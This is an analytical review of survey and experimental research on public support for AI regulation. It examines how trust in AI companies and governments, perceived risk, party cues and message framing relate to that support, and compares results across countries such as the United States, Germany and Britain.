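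Some of the elite difference may be a difference between countries. The survey classed 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese respondents as high-income, compared with 13% of Americans and Germans. India and China must therefore be overrepresented among the elites, and they are also the two countries where people preferred safety least. China had the strongest preference for government. The study doesn't report an elite comparison that adjusts for country, so the gaps within each country could be considerably smaller.

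### When holding risk fixed hides the effect of trust

The main weakness of the seven-country regression is that it controls for perceived risk. If trusting the companies that build AI makes people see less risk in it, the estimate leaves out that part of trust's effect on support for restrictions.

Suppose 100 people trust AI companies and 100 do not. In both groups, 80% of those who see a high risk and 40% of those who see a low risk want regulation.

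| Group | See a high risk | Of whom want regulation | See a low risk | Of whom want regulation | Total who want regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who trust AI companies | 20 | 16 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 100 who do not | 80 | 64 | 20 | 8 | 72 |

People who distrust AI companies are 24 points more likely to want regulation. But among people who perceive the same risk, trust makes no difference, so a regression that controls for perceived risk would estimate an effect of zero.

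Three explanations would produce exactly the same table, and whether zero is the right answer depends on which is true. If trust in the companies made people see less risk, then trust reduced support for regulation by 24 points through perceived risk. Researchers call this mediation. But people might first conclude that AI is dangerous and then lose faith in those who build it. In that case changing their trust would not change their support for regulation, and zero would be correct. A general liking for technology could also produce both trust and a sense of safety.

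In the seven-country survey, people with more trust in technology firms saw less risk in AI. The correlation was −0.37, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Trust could therefore reduce support for regulation by making AI seem safer. But the correlation between trust in technology firms and support for regulation was only 0.04, without controlling for other factors. If trust strongly reduced support in this way, that correlation should have been clearly negative.

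With only these three variables, the overall correlation can be divided into a part that remains when risk is held fixed and a part that runs through risk:

0.04 ≈ 0.09 + (−0.37 × 0.14)

The link between perceived risk and support for restrictions is 0.14 when trust is held fixed. The part of the link between trust and support that runs through perceived risk is about −0.05. This is negative, as the mediation account predicts, but it only partly offsets a small positive link between trust and support. The correlation between trust in government and support was similarly small, at 0.06.

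These correlations pool the seven countries, which could hide a stronger pattern within each one. China had the highest support for regulation and was the most optimistic about AI, which weakens the pooled link between risk and support. A rough calculation from the regression allows for country differences. Suppose that people with low trust in technology firms are 30 percentage points more likely than people with high trust to see AI as a high rather than a low risk. The part of the effect that runs through risk would then be 0.30 × 0.634, or about 0.19 points. Subtracting this from 0.133 leaves an overall effect of about −0.06 on the seven-point scale, still very small. Running the same regression without perceived risk would replace this guess with an estimate.

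### What a German survey adds

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a survey that the polling firm Forsa conducted for the German federal government in June 2023. Forsa interviewed a random sample of 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over by telephone, and 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI.

The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that help to predict one another. A regression relates one outcome to a list of possible influences, while a network can also show links among those influences. Software chose most of the arrows by balancing fit to the data against simplicity, but the researchers ruled out in advance any arrows from opinions about AI to age or voting intention. The arrows therefore partly reflect assumptions and don't prove causation.

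Cremaschi and colleagues did not include trust among their variables, although they discuss it when interpreting their results. The strongest predictor of support for legal requirements was a person's view of the European Union's planned AI rules. Support was 93% among people who thought the rules were not strict enough, 92% among those who thought them appropriate and 73% among those who thought them too strict. Voting intention was the next strongest predictor, with support at 94% on the left and 88% on the right.

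The researchers treat respondents' views of EU rules as a judgement of how well institutions perform, but these views are a poor measure of trust. Someone could say the rules were not strict enough because they distrusted AI companies, or because they trusted the EU to do more. People who call rules "too strict" are also, unsurprisingly, less keen on having them. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's plans, so most were judging something new to them.

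The paper reports that people's view of EU rules explains 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements, but its formula gives only about 4.5% when applied to the percentages it reports. The published figure is probably a share of the variation that the network can predict, rather than of all the variation in people's answers. Those answers varied little, since nine in ten people gave the same one.

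That near-unanimity also limits what can be learned from the survey about perceived risk, because a yes-or-no question that nearly everyone answers "yes" can't distinguish someone who wants a labelling rule from someone who wants a ban. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was by far the best predictor of whether people thought the EU rules were strict enough, but it hardly predicted support for legal requirements. In the network, fearful people were more likely to answer "not strict enough" and less likely to answer "appropriate", but people who gave these two answers supported legal requirements almost equally. The network's percentages imply 91% support among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI and 88% among those who strongly disagreed.

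Lundgren and Tallberg cite Ehret's *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (2022) as earlier cross-national evidence that attitudes to regulation centre on what people think AI will do. They also cite work by König and colleagues (2023) on regulatory preferences and AI's sustainability problems. They cite neither for a finding about trust.

### Support for a slowdown or a ban

Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" commits a person to very little. AI companies call for some regulation, so trusting them is no reason to disagree. Trusting them is more of a reason to oppose a slowdown, which would stop the companies from doing what they are trying to do.

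Bullock and colleagues analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave between May and July 2023. The sample came from online panels, with quotas to match the population. Three questions measured support for slowing AI development, two of them about government regulation and one about public campaigns. Another three measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

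The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. A coefficient of −0.27 means that people whose trust was one standard deviation higher supported restrictions 0.27 standard deviations less on average, holding the other characteristics in the model fixed. The correlations do not adjust for other characteristics.

| Predictor | Slowdown: correlation | Slowdown: risk not held fixed | Slowdown: risk held fixed | Ban: correlation | Ban: risk not held fixed | Ban: risk held fixed |
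|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government, three questions | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in government, one question | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | – | 0.49 | 0.64 | – | 0.59 |

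In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who distrust companies are clearly more likely to want restrictions. Perceived risk also accounts for much more of this link than in the seven-country survey. When the model holds perceived risk constant, about half of the link between trust in companies and opposition to a slowdown disappears, and the link with opposition to bans disappears entirely. The researchers suggest that trust in companies may matter most through its effect on perceived risk. Their data fit that explanation, but would fit equally well if people lost trust in companies because they think AI is dangerous.

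The survey's measure of trust in companies makes the direction of causation especially hard to establish. One of its questions asked whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it. Someone who answers "no" is both expressing distrust of the companies and describing a danger of AI. The measure of perceived risk asked whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. The two measures don't really capture separate attitudes, one of which could cause the other.

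According to the paper's abstract, people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when the model also accounts for trust in companies and in AI technologies. In the simple correlations, people who trusted governments were *less* likely to want a slowdown (−0.28 on the single trust question). The reason is that people who trusted governments also tended to trust the companies (a correlation of 0.68), and people who trusted the companies saw less need to slow them down.

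The simple correlation is the better guide to whether someone wants AI slowed when all we know is that they distrust the government, and it suggests that they probably do. The regression is more relevant to what would happen if confidence in government fell while trust in companies stayed the same. If the link is causal, support for a slowdown would fall a little.

The trust question's wording may have strengthened the link between trust in governments and trust in companies. Respondents were told that AI systems "include many different parts" and asked how much they trusted several of them, including companies and governments, so some may have rated AI as a whole each time.

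Believing that governments can regulate AI seems to matter more than trusting them. The three-question measure, which adds two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, is more than twice as strongly linked to support for a slowdown as the trust question alone (0.23 compared with 0.09). This gives some support to the hypothesis that people want fewer rules when they don't expect government to make them work.

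Even so, support for restrictions is only a little lower among people who doubt the government. Support for a slowdown averaged 4.79 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.56. A person one standard deviation below average in this kind of confidence, and otherwise average, would score about 4.79 − 0.23 × 1.56, or 4.4, which is still on the side of slowing down. This helps explain why so many Americans want more regulation even though they don't expect the government to do it well.

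People who use AI more may be less keen on restricting it partly because they trust the technology and its makers more. Before the model included trust, Americans with more exposure to AI and news about it were less supportive of a slowdown (coefficient −0.16). Once it included trust, exposure no longer made a clear difference.

The survey's format may exaggerate these links. The questions on perceived risk and on bans all asked whether people agreed with a worried statement about AI or a proposal to stop it, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would score high on both. One of the slowdown questions was worded in the opposite direction, which partly cancels this tendency, and perceived risk does predict support for a slowdown less strongly than support for bans. The researchers ran a standard check for this bias and found no sign of a serious problem, but they acknowledge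 that the check can't rule one out.

A person's general attitude to risk could also influence both trust and opposition to a slowdown. *Support for AI Development* (2024), based on a daily survey of American adults, found that people who were more willing to take risks were more supportive of further AI development, with a coefficient of 0.203. The survey measured trust in other people rather than in institutions, and the paper suggests institutional trust as a more promising subject for future work. If people who are willing to take risks also trust new industries more readily, their attitude to risk explains some of the apparent effect of trusting AI companies.

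Mediation can't explain why the American and seven-country results differ on companies, because the correlation between trust in companies and support for restrictions was −0.41 in the American survey and 0.04 in the seven-country survey with nothing held fixed. The main reason is probably that "requires regulation" is a mild phrase. But the trust questions also differed. The seven-country question was about confidence in technology companies in general, which include phone makers and online shops, while the American questions were about the creators of AI and whether they put safety before profit. The surveys were also two and a half years apart. Asking the same people about both outcomes, with both kinds of trust question, would show how much each difference matters.

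## Experiments and deliberations that change what people are told

Reading one statement about AI can change people's support for political intervention by several points, but the effect may fade within two months. An ordinary poll can show that people who expect AI to destroy jobs also want regulation, but not whether one view causes the other. In an experiment, researchers give a message to a randomly chosen group of respondents and not to the rest. The two groups are then alike on average in age, party and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than the margin of error probably comes from the message.

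A study needs a much larger sample to show which groups a message works on than to show that it works on average. Suppose a study estimates the average effect with a margin of error of m points, and half the participants are Democrats and half are Republicans. The margin is about 1.4m for the effect within each party and about 2m for the difference between the two effects. Detecting a party difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect.

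### Messages about extinction

Some critics say that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Participants from the online platform Prolific read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, that were all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the tone would not vary with the topic.

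The table shows how the existential headlines changed participants' ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
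| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
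| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Study 3 was large enough to make the second finding informative. Its unadjusted p-values imply that the headlines probably lowered none of the three ratings of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

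Study 2 is the exception, with a fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms. Chance would not easily produce so large a difference from the Study 3 result. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harms, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. The country or the format may have contributed to the difference, but an effect that disappears when the researchers change the format gives little support to the critics.

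Hoes and Gilardi do not report effects by age, education, party or AI use in the article's main text. Study 3 appears precise enough to detect a party difference of about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. That is nearly as large as the average effect, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The article's main results also concern beliefs about AI rather than support for restricting it, and a person can come to think AI is more dangerous without wanting it slowed. The results don't settle the critics' complaint about institutions either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that talk of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention, even if individual readers worry about present harms as much as before.

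Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI people find most compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. The researchers showed 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

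A ranking like this can't show that any of the messages works, because one theme would come last whether all six persuaded people or none did. The order also depends on a few sentences. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have had an even score, and three different messages about extinction might also have done better. The youngest group probably contained little more than a hundred people, so its more favorable view of extinction messages needs confirming in a larger sample.

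### Statements by an unnamed politician

An experiment with a control group shows more clearly what a warning about jobs does. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 of them read no statement. The rest read one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

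- an optimistic one, which predicted new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI
- a pessimistic one, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers
- a balanced one, which called the future uncertain and promised to do both

Everyone then answered the question "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" In the control group, 64% said yes. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

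| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition on AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

The margins of error on the effects in the first row are about 2.5 points, so the pessimistic statement clearly raised demand for intervention and the optimistic one probably lowered it. Support for particular policies followed the arguments less closely. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, though the evidence is borderline. Reading about the subject may alone have caused the increase.

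The pessimistic statement about jobs made respondents more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign a petition, which casts doubt on the idea that such warnings mobilise people. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% went on to do so. This gap fits Dreksler and colleagues' caution that people's views do not translate directly into action.

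Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in the effects by political ideology, knowledge of AI or country. However, the margin of error on a difference between two equal halves of the sample would be about 5 points, so the pessimistic statement could have moved people on the left by 9 points and people on the right by 5 without the difference being statistically significant.

People's existing expectations made more difference. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among those who had been optimistic. The statements therefore generally drew people toward the middle. Among respondents over 65, however, they made the choice of petitions more polarised. The researchers compared many groups, so this age difference could be due to chance.

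About two months later, the researchers re-interviewed 2,991 of the respondents and found no remaining differences between the groups. At that sample size, the margin of error for the comparison between the pessimistic and control groups is about 5 points. The original 6.7-point effect had probably shrunk, but half of it could have remained undetected. Between the two interviews, Donald Trump had won the presidential election and the German government had fallen.

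### Party cues

That experiment didn't give the politician a party, so it can't show whether voters follow their own party on AI. Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of respondents that President Trump opposes a rule requiring safety tests, then comparing Republicans' support for the rule in the two halves.

Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on party cues, using a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Party cues could have an even stronger effect on views of AI, because many voters have no settled view of it, or a weaker one, because voters may not yet think their party knows best about AI.

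Among legislators, party positions on AI took time to form. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of early AI policy in state and national politics, found broad bipartisan support for action and attributed this partly to the lack of established party cues. An experiment from 2024 may therefore understate the effect a party cue would have now.

Researchers differ somewhat on how easily politicians could divide the public over AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes work by Borwein and colleagues, who found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divisions in North America and concluded that politicians could easily exploit this. Battiston and colleagues found that political statements mostly made opinion less polarised, and suggest that this is why parties have avoided the subject.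 Both findings could be true, because arguments from a politician without a party may draw people together, while the same arguments from a Republican or a Democrat may drive them apart.

*Support for AI Development*, a daily survey, found that from December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did. This hints that party affects people's views, but the election was not a randomized experiment, so the survey can't separate a response to party leaders from other changes that winter.

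Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects votes. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. Each respondent considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, who was randomly described as wanting to make AI companies liable for harm to children, to limit state regulation of AI, or to speed up permits for power plants that supply data centers.

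Candidates who backed liability for harm to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. Republican candidates who backed limiting state regulation lost support in the most Republican states, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not elsewhere. Trump had signed an order aimed at limiting state regulation, but respondents did not read about his position, so those who rejected the policy weren't necessarily rejecting his lead.

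The sample is also too small for comparisons between the smallest groups. Two candidate parties, three positions, two kinds of voter and three groups of states make 36 combinations, with about 170 people in each on average. The survey concentrated on five Republican states and one closely divided state, so the groups from Democratic states must be smaller. A net score (the share more likely to support the candidate minus the share less likely) can have a margin of error of about 12 points in a group of 170. The Institute opposes limits on state regulation. Toscano and Stone advise treating people's reports of how they would vote with caution.

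Another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, could help explain why party matters. Researchers plan to ask random groups to think about their economic or cultural identity before they answer questions on AI policy. If thinking about cultural identity pushes Democrats and Republicans further apart, the partisan gap may have little to do with how either side expects AI to affect its jobs.

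### Speakers, misconduct and safeguards

The simplest way to test whether trust affects opinion is to keep a message the same and change the speaker. Toscano and Stone ran half of this test by asking voters about public figures' statements without naming the speakers.

| Speaker, hidden from respondents | Statement in brief | Agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60 |
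| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man | 44 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38 |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | cut red tape to help American companies win | 35 |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | developing AI is a moral obligation | 32 |

Since nobody knew who had spoken, the differences come from what the statements said, not from the speakers' reputations. A second random group could have seen the speakers' names. If agreement with Altman's statement had dropped from 38% to 30% in that group, the 8 points would measure how much his name reduced agreement. Attributing the same sentence to an AI company, a government agency and a university scientist in turn would also be useful, because real speakers rarely say the same thing.

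Telling people about misconduct can also lower trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) studied reactions to campaigns' use of AI, including deception. In one experiment, participants learned about deceptive uses by either Democratic or Republican candidates and answered a question about a moratorium on AI. Politicians, not the companies that built the AI, were responsible for the deception, so even a rise in support for a moratorium would be weak evidence about trust in AI companies. In the paper's 2024 preprint, 41% of a sample of 1,477 people who strongly preferred Republicans to Democrats agreed that powerful AI systems should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being.

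An experiment on the companies themselves would have to avoid changing people's minds about the technology. Suppose a story about misconduct lowers the share who trust AI companies by 20 points and raises support for a slowdown by 5 points. If the story works only through trust, then

effect of trust = change in support ÷ change in trust = 5 ÷ (−20) = −0.25

so each 10-point loss of trust adds 2.5 points of support for a slowdown. But if the story is about a company that hid a failed safety test, readers also learn that its AI failed a safety test. Some of the 5 points would then come from fear of AI. A story about the same company evading tax would be a cleaner test, because it gives people a reason to distrust the company and tells them nothing about its systems.

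Reassuring messages have the same problem in reverse, because describing a company's safeguards makes both the company and its products look better. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans on how presenting AI's environmental impact as positive or negative affects beliefs and policy preferences. Even if a positive account of the technology made people want fewer rules, reassurance about the companies might not have the same effect.

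Experiments may also need larger samples than researchers expect. In the 2023 American survey by Bullock and colleagues, one standard deviation more trust in AI companies was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for a slowdown. If that link is entirely causal, a message that lowers trust by 0.2 standard deviations would raise support for a slowdown by 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 5,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. To have the same chance of detecting an equally large difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans, it would need about 43,000 people in total. A study of 2,000 people that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that trust doesn't affect support for a slowdown.

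### Learning before answering

In a deliberative poll, organisers question a random sample of citizens, give them briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and with experts, and then ask the same questions again. A citizens' panel is usually smaller and ends with written recommendations. Both are meant to show what the public would think if it had time to learn about a subject, which may be quite different from what it thinks now.

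The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a shorter method, in which respondents weigh arguments for and against a proposal before judging it, without meeting each other. According to the questionnaire for its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults from opt-in panels took part in July and August 2025. One proposal was an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it. Respondents considered the objection that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons anyway. They also read arguments in favour, including the risk of the weapons getting out of control, and 74–81% found these convincing.

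In the end, 74% supported the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Support was 71% in very Republican states and 76% in very Democratic ones. If the program's four groups of states were equal in size, the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 7 points. Learning about the weapons may have brought the parties together, or they may have agreed from the start. A treaty on weapons is also very different from a slowdown in AI development.

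Support had been 81% in 2024. If both surveys had a 3-point margin of error, the margin on the change is about 4 points, so the fall is probably real. But it compares two years, not answers before and after a discussion. To measure the effect of the arguments, the program would have to ask a random group that hadn't read them the same treaty question. A third group that read and discussed the arguments would show the added effect of discussion.

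Studies that question the same people before and after a briefing also need a control group that answers both questionnaires without the briefing. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether answers changed because of the briefing, the news, or the thinking prompted by the first questionnaire. Studies also need to ask about trust separately, both before and after, because someone who learns how hard AI is to regulate may want more regulation and have less confidence that the government can do it.

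A common objection to deliberation is that the organisers choose the materials. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues gives some idea of how much that could matter. Demand for intervention was about 9 points higher after three pessimistic paragraphs than after three optimistic ones, and even the balanced statement raised it by 4 points compared with no statement. Organisers can make deliberate bias less likely by asking opponents and supporters of regulation to approve the briefing together. They still have to decide whether a day on AI should be mostly about jobs, weapons or extinction, and that choice may affect the outcome as much as the wording of the briefing.

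### Campaigns and real incidents

The balanced statement is a rough guide to how voters would react to hearing both arguments in an election campaign. Its effect was +4.0, compared with about +2 for the average of the pessimistic effect (+6.7) and the optimistic effect (−2.6). The difference is within the margin of error, so the two arguments may simply offset each other, with the pessimistic one somewhat stronger. But a single politician made both arguments, whereas in a campaign each side answers the other. Respondents also had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before continuing, and voters who scroll past an advertisement would probably react less.

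Campaigns also select their messages. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, criticises an AI survey by Blue Rose Research for being presented as a neutral study of opinion when its purpose was to find the rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". It is sensible for a campaign to measure this, but a message that wins such a test has not been tested against the reply Republicans would write after seeing it. If the pollster tried many messages, the winner's apparent strength may also be partly luck.

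Real incidents pose a different problem, because researchers can't withhold the news from a control group. If an experiment after the agent incidents of 2026 showed one group headlines about AI escaping control, some people in both groups would already know the news. The experiment might therefore find no effect even if the original reports had changed many minds. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment, could provide a baseline. It was due to run from 16 to 27 June 2026, before news of the incidents, and to measure support for AI regulation after randomly assigned groups had watched different videos. Repeating it with the same videos would show whether support in the comparison group had risen since June, and whether the videos still made as much difference.

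## Comparisons between countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, and a smaller share of them trust their own country to regulate it than in most other countries. Party also influences this trust in other countries. The American age pattern is more unusual, because older people were clearly more concerned than younger people in most of the countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025.

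*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew surveys in 25 countries. The table gives the results for eleven of them, and its last line gives the median for all 25.

| Spring 2025 | More concerned than excited (%) | More excited than concerned (%) | Trust own country to regulate AI (%) | Trust the EU (%) | Trust the US (%) | Trust China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
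| United States | 50 | 10 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 47 | 10 | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 13 | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| France | 35 | 15 | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| South Africa | 30 | 18 | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Japan | 28 | 16 | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 20 | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| India | 19 | 16 | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
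| South Korea | 16 | 22 | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 16 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

### How unusual American worry is

Americans may appear more concerned than people in most other countries partly because of how Pew surveyed them. Most Americans and many Australians answered online, while interviewers spoke to people by telephone or face to face in 23 of the countries. The United States and Australia were two of the three most concerned countries, and people may give more positive answers to an interviewer than they do online. However, Italy was just as concerned as the United States, and Pew polled Italians by telephone.

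Americans are also among the most pessimistic about AI in other surveys. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. The United States and Canada had the most negative views of what AI would do to society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil had the most positive. It is unclear why Brazil was among the most positive countries in this poll but among the most concerned in Pew's survey. The two questions differ, and the samples may have included different kinds of Brazilians.

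In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey of 37 countries, the median share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 40% in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones (*Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries*, 2026). The gap was wider on jobs, with medians of 55% and 36% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. More people in middle-income countries were unsure about this (34%, compared with 22%), but that explains little of the difference. Excluding them gives roughly 71% and 55%, though this calculation isn't strictly valid because the medians come from different countries.

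People in a country can widely expect AI to destroy jobs even when few are worried about AI overall. IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*, a Portuguese news report on the 2026 survey, says that at least about seven in ten adults in Australia, South Korea and the United States expected AI to destroy jobs. Yet only 16% of South Koreans had been mainly concerned about AI a year earlier, the lowest share of the 25 countries.

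Gallup's international results look much more optimistic than Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also notes high levels of worry in Western countries, so Gallup and Pew agree that the pessimists are mainly there.

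Surveys can differ on whether positive or negative feelings about AI are more common because so many people have both. In Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited, while 37% were mainly concerned and about 14% mainly excited. If most of that 41% chose "positive" when asked to pick one, positive feelings would be more common. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) supports this explanation, since it found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and often occurred in the same people. Among people under 35 in its 32 countries, an average of 56% were excited and 52% were nervous, both higher than in any other age group.

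### Age, gender and education

In 2025, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI in 19 of the 25 countries on Pew's chart (the number in the report's text is 18). The gap was 41 percentage points in Greece, 24 in Japan and 15 in Germany. The United States had the smallest gap of the 19, at 7 points.

These gaps may understate the difference among people with an opinion. In ten of those countries, including Greece, older adults were less likely to answer the question, which lowers their share in every category.

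The American age gap was much wider in 2023, before young Americans grew more worried. Young people elsewhere may be starting to grow more worried too. IOL reports that in 2026 adults under 35 were more worried than older people about job losses in Canada, France, Sweden, Singapore, India, Indonesia and Malaysia. But young people can expect fewer jobs and still be less concerned than older people about AI as a whole, so repeating the question on concern would give better evidence.

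Britain shows the usual international pattern in more detail. The figures come from Poushter and colleagues, whose British interviews took place in early 2025.

| Answer | British groups compared | Shares (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | ages 18–34, 35–49, 50 and over | 31, 35, 46 |
| More concerned than excited | men, women | 32, 47 |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | ages 18–34, 35–49, 50 and over | 56, 49, 27 |
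| Trust the UK to regulate AI | mainly concerned, both equally, mainly excited | 47, 63, 67 |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI | without and with postsecondary education | 49, 67 |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI | favourable and unfavourable to Reform UK | 46, 63 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI | left, centre, right | 29, 35, 46 |

British women were more concerned about AI than British men, as in the United States. In 19 countries, people with more education were more likely to trust the EU on AI. Brexit therefore can't fully explain the British education gap in trust, though that gap may have more to do with Brexit than with AI. In about half of the 25 countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, which fits the American finding that graduates expect more benefit from it.

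Reform UK supporters' distrust of the EU is typical of right-wing populist parties in Europe. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of the Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. In Britain and most of the other European countries surveyed, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did, so this distrust isn't part of a general dislike of AI regulators on the right.

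### Trust in one's own country and in others

In the United States, more people distrusted their country to regulate AI (47%) than trusted it (44%), while the median across the 25 countries was 55% trust and 32% distrust. Even 44% looks high compared with Pew's domestic surveys, in which more than six in ten US adults lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. The international question was about the country rather than its government, which probably made people more likely to express trust. The 55% therefore doesn't measure how many people think their politicians can manage AI.

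Trust differed by party in most countries. In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (36%) to trust the United States. Republicans had been more sceptical than Democrats on Pew's government question in 2024, so the reversal seems to have come quickly. In most of the other countries, whose governments ranged from left to right, supporters of the governing party were also more trusting than non-supporters. But Poushter and colleagues counted people who named no party as non-supporters. If such people distrust institutions in general, including them would widen the gap whichever party governed.

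People's opinions of a foreign power seem to affect whether they trust it to regulate AI. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Probably few of them were comparing the EU's AI Act with American or Chinese rules. India shows even more clearly that trust need not depend on knowledge of AI rules. Only 46% of Indians said they had heard or read anything about AI, but 89% trusted India to regulate it, so at least 43% expressed trust without saying they had heard of the technology.

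Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that, across 12 countries, a median of 43% trust China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. In Pew's 2025 survey, the EU ranked first, followed by the United States and then China, but that survey covered a different set of countries. It included nine EU members and many other rich countries, whereas most of the 12 countries in the 2026 survey are middle-income.

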